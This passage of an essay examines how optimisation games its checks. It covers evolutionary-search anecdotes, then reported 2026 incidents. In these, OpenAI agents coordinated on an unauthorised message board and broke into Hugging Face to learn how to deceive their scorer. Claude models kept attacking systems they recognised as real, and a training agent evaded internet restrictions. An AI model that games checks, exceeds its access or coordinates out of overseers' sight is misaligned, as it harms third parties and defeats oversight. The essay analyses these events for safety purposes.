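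In one case, a researcher named Feldt searched for a controller to brake aircraft landing on a ship. The search almost immediately found controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. These controllers would have wrecked aircraft if used on a real ship, but the search damaged nothing because it ran in a simulator.

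Fixing one error may only reveal the next. A group of physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new result broke a different physical law. They then gave up on the collaboration.

The scoring rule can be at fault even when the simulator is accurate. GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving them, was run on faulty sorting code. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's repaired version passed by always returning an empty list. The short check that would make Flint's sorting network safe would have rejected this repair, because it also compares the output with the input.

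In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran during the search, before anyone had considered using it. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. A program under repair has to run on a real computer, and this one had permission to delete files, whereas Feldt's controllers could only send numbers to a simulator.

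A check can also lose its value if the search is tested against it too often. The computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying small self-copying programs, wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

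Retraining a model until it passes a safety test creates the same pressure, because this selects for passing the test. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being surprising, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the model would never have reached a release gate.

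According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the behaviour started during training. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. One team noticed signs of both in late May. Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on 4 July. The people who dealt with the outage did not know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

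In the evaluation, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that were stuck began looking for help on outside services, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the attack the next day.

METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, all of which should have been working alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR (2026) documents agents that joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

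OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed: cheating for reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and taking on other agents' goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board.

Most of the agents already had the right answer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a general method of cheating within four hours. But they had read the published description of the evaluation and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they found the answer. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check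 how agents found the answer, so the attack gained them nothing, even by their own measure of success.

This resembles the GenProg search, in which a candidate produced by random variation deleted the target files. Unlike that candidate, the agents planned and could act on other people's computers.

Training probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, training was the base optimiser, and it was selecting for models that looked for ways around the task while those models were already acting on shared systems.

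OpenAI had also left off the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later tests on the same evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. If that is right, the test was far more dangerous than the same task would have been inside the finished product.

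OpenAI also says its monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered these evaluations. This is plausible, but the claim is about the monitor OpenAI was using in late August, when the company knew what to look for.

The outside investigators can't confirm the account of the causes in training. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and OpenAI's plans for preventing another one. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

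### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs involved three models and three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

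Anthropic and an outside company that ran the evaluations had misunderstood each other, and the test machines had an open internet connection, so these models did not have to break out of anything. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In one case, the model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

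Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits the starting conditions better than it fits everything the models did afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked one company in four runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

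Anthropic rightly warns against reading a trend into three incidents. The models faced different tasks, and nobody ran them under the same conditions.

Much like Layzell, the designers were wrong about what the candidates they were testing could connect to. The claim that a laboratory is isolated is also a specification, and an error in it can go unnoticed for months if nobody tests it.

METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large AI companies' agents, such as going against what users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases are not limited to systems in development.

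### The training run of 20 September

The cybersecurity evaluations were unusual tests because they instructed models to attack something. A training run is closer to what design search ordinarily means. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

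An intermediate version of the model acted on something outside training when it asked a chatbot a question, so this run was no longer purely design search. A question like this does far less damage than a break-in. The incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI described new controls to isolate its riskier research from the internet.

At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A pre-release check can stop a product in this way, but it would have come too late for the agent of 20 September, which contacted an outside system during training.

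### Checking the search before it starts

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the check earlier, so that a safety case comes before each frontier training run, meaning a run intended to produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the proposal, it would include the case for containment.

Arguing for safety before training addresses the right stage, but it is harder than checking a finished design because there is no model to test. Developers have the records of earlier models, a description of the sandbox (the isolated computers on which the agents run) and a plan for monitoring. From these they have to show that containment will hold against abilities nobody has measured. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the agents got through by using flaws that nobody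 knew about.

The number of runs makes the standard very demanding. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. Anthropic would need to reduce the rate to about one in 14 million to have only a 1% chance of even one such run in another 141,006.

Even that calculation treats the runs as independent. OpenAI's agents were not, because one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others through the message board. Drexler expected defectors to undermine large conspiracies among AI systems. In July, some agents did refuse to take part in the attack, and some sometimes acted to stop transfers of private data, but this was not enough to prevent it.

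A containment failure can do little harm if somebody notices it quickly, so a good safety case would also cover monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that let models at or above a certain capability use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

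In effect, this puts a runtime monitor into the design stage. Training suits such a monitor because there is an obvious safe action. A developer can stop the run and lose only time and money, but stopping does not recover what has already left the sandbox. Half an hour was half the time that Claude's malicious package was publicly available.

Developers could reduce the risk further by giving agents fewer connections, but agents need some of those connections to do their work. OpenAI's agents could reach the shared service because they needed it to install software. An agent that can't install software is easier to contain, but it can do less of the work the developer is training it for.

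### When the designer is an agent

The heating program only scores gains, and a network in training mostly does the tasks its training environment presents. But AI companies increasingly assign design work to agents that decide for themselves what to do next.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is a level on Anthropic's own scale at which Claude leads the work and people supervise it. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges such work could affect both the work and the measurement. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the important decisions, since a person who sets a project's direction may make only a few of its choices, including the most important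 ones.

Even a much lower figure would be a problem for the idea of a passive searcher. An agent doing research writes code, starts experiments, installs software and uses other people's results. In Demski's terms, each of these is control, because the agent acts in a world it can't reset. The design stage then contains a controller whose actions have effects even if nobody uses the design.

Suppose the heating engineer asks an agent to find the best gain. The agent might compare 200 gains in the simulator, as the old program did. It might also decide that the simulator is inaccurate and try some gains on the real building overnight, or copy the occupants' records to an outside computer to better model when they are at home. It then returns a single number, 0.4. The engineer can inspect that number and prove that the room will approach its target temperature before installing it in a thermostat,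 but neither check would reveal whether the agent had left the occupants cold overnight or leaked their records.

The agent could also have changed the simulator or the scoring rule, in which case 0.4 may not be a good gain. The engineer can guard against this by keeping the final test, like Dalrymple's proof checker, out of the agent's control. That test protects only the product, so to protect the occupants during the search, the engineer also has to limit which systems the agent can reach, record what it does, and be able to stop it, as with any other controller.
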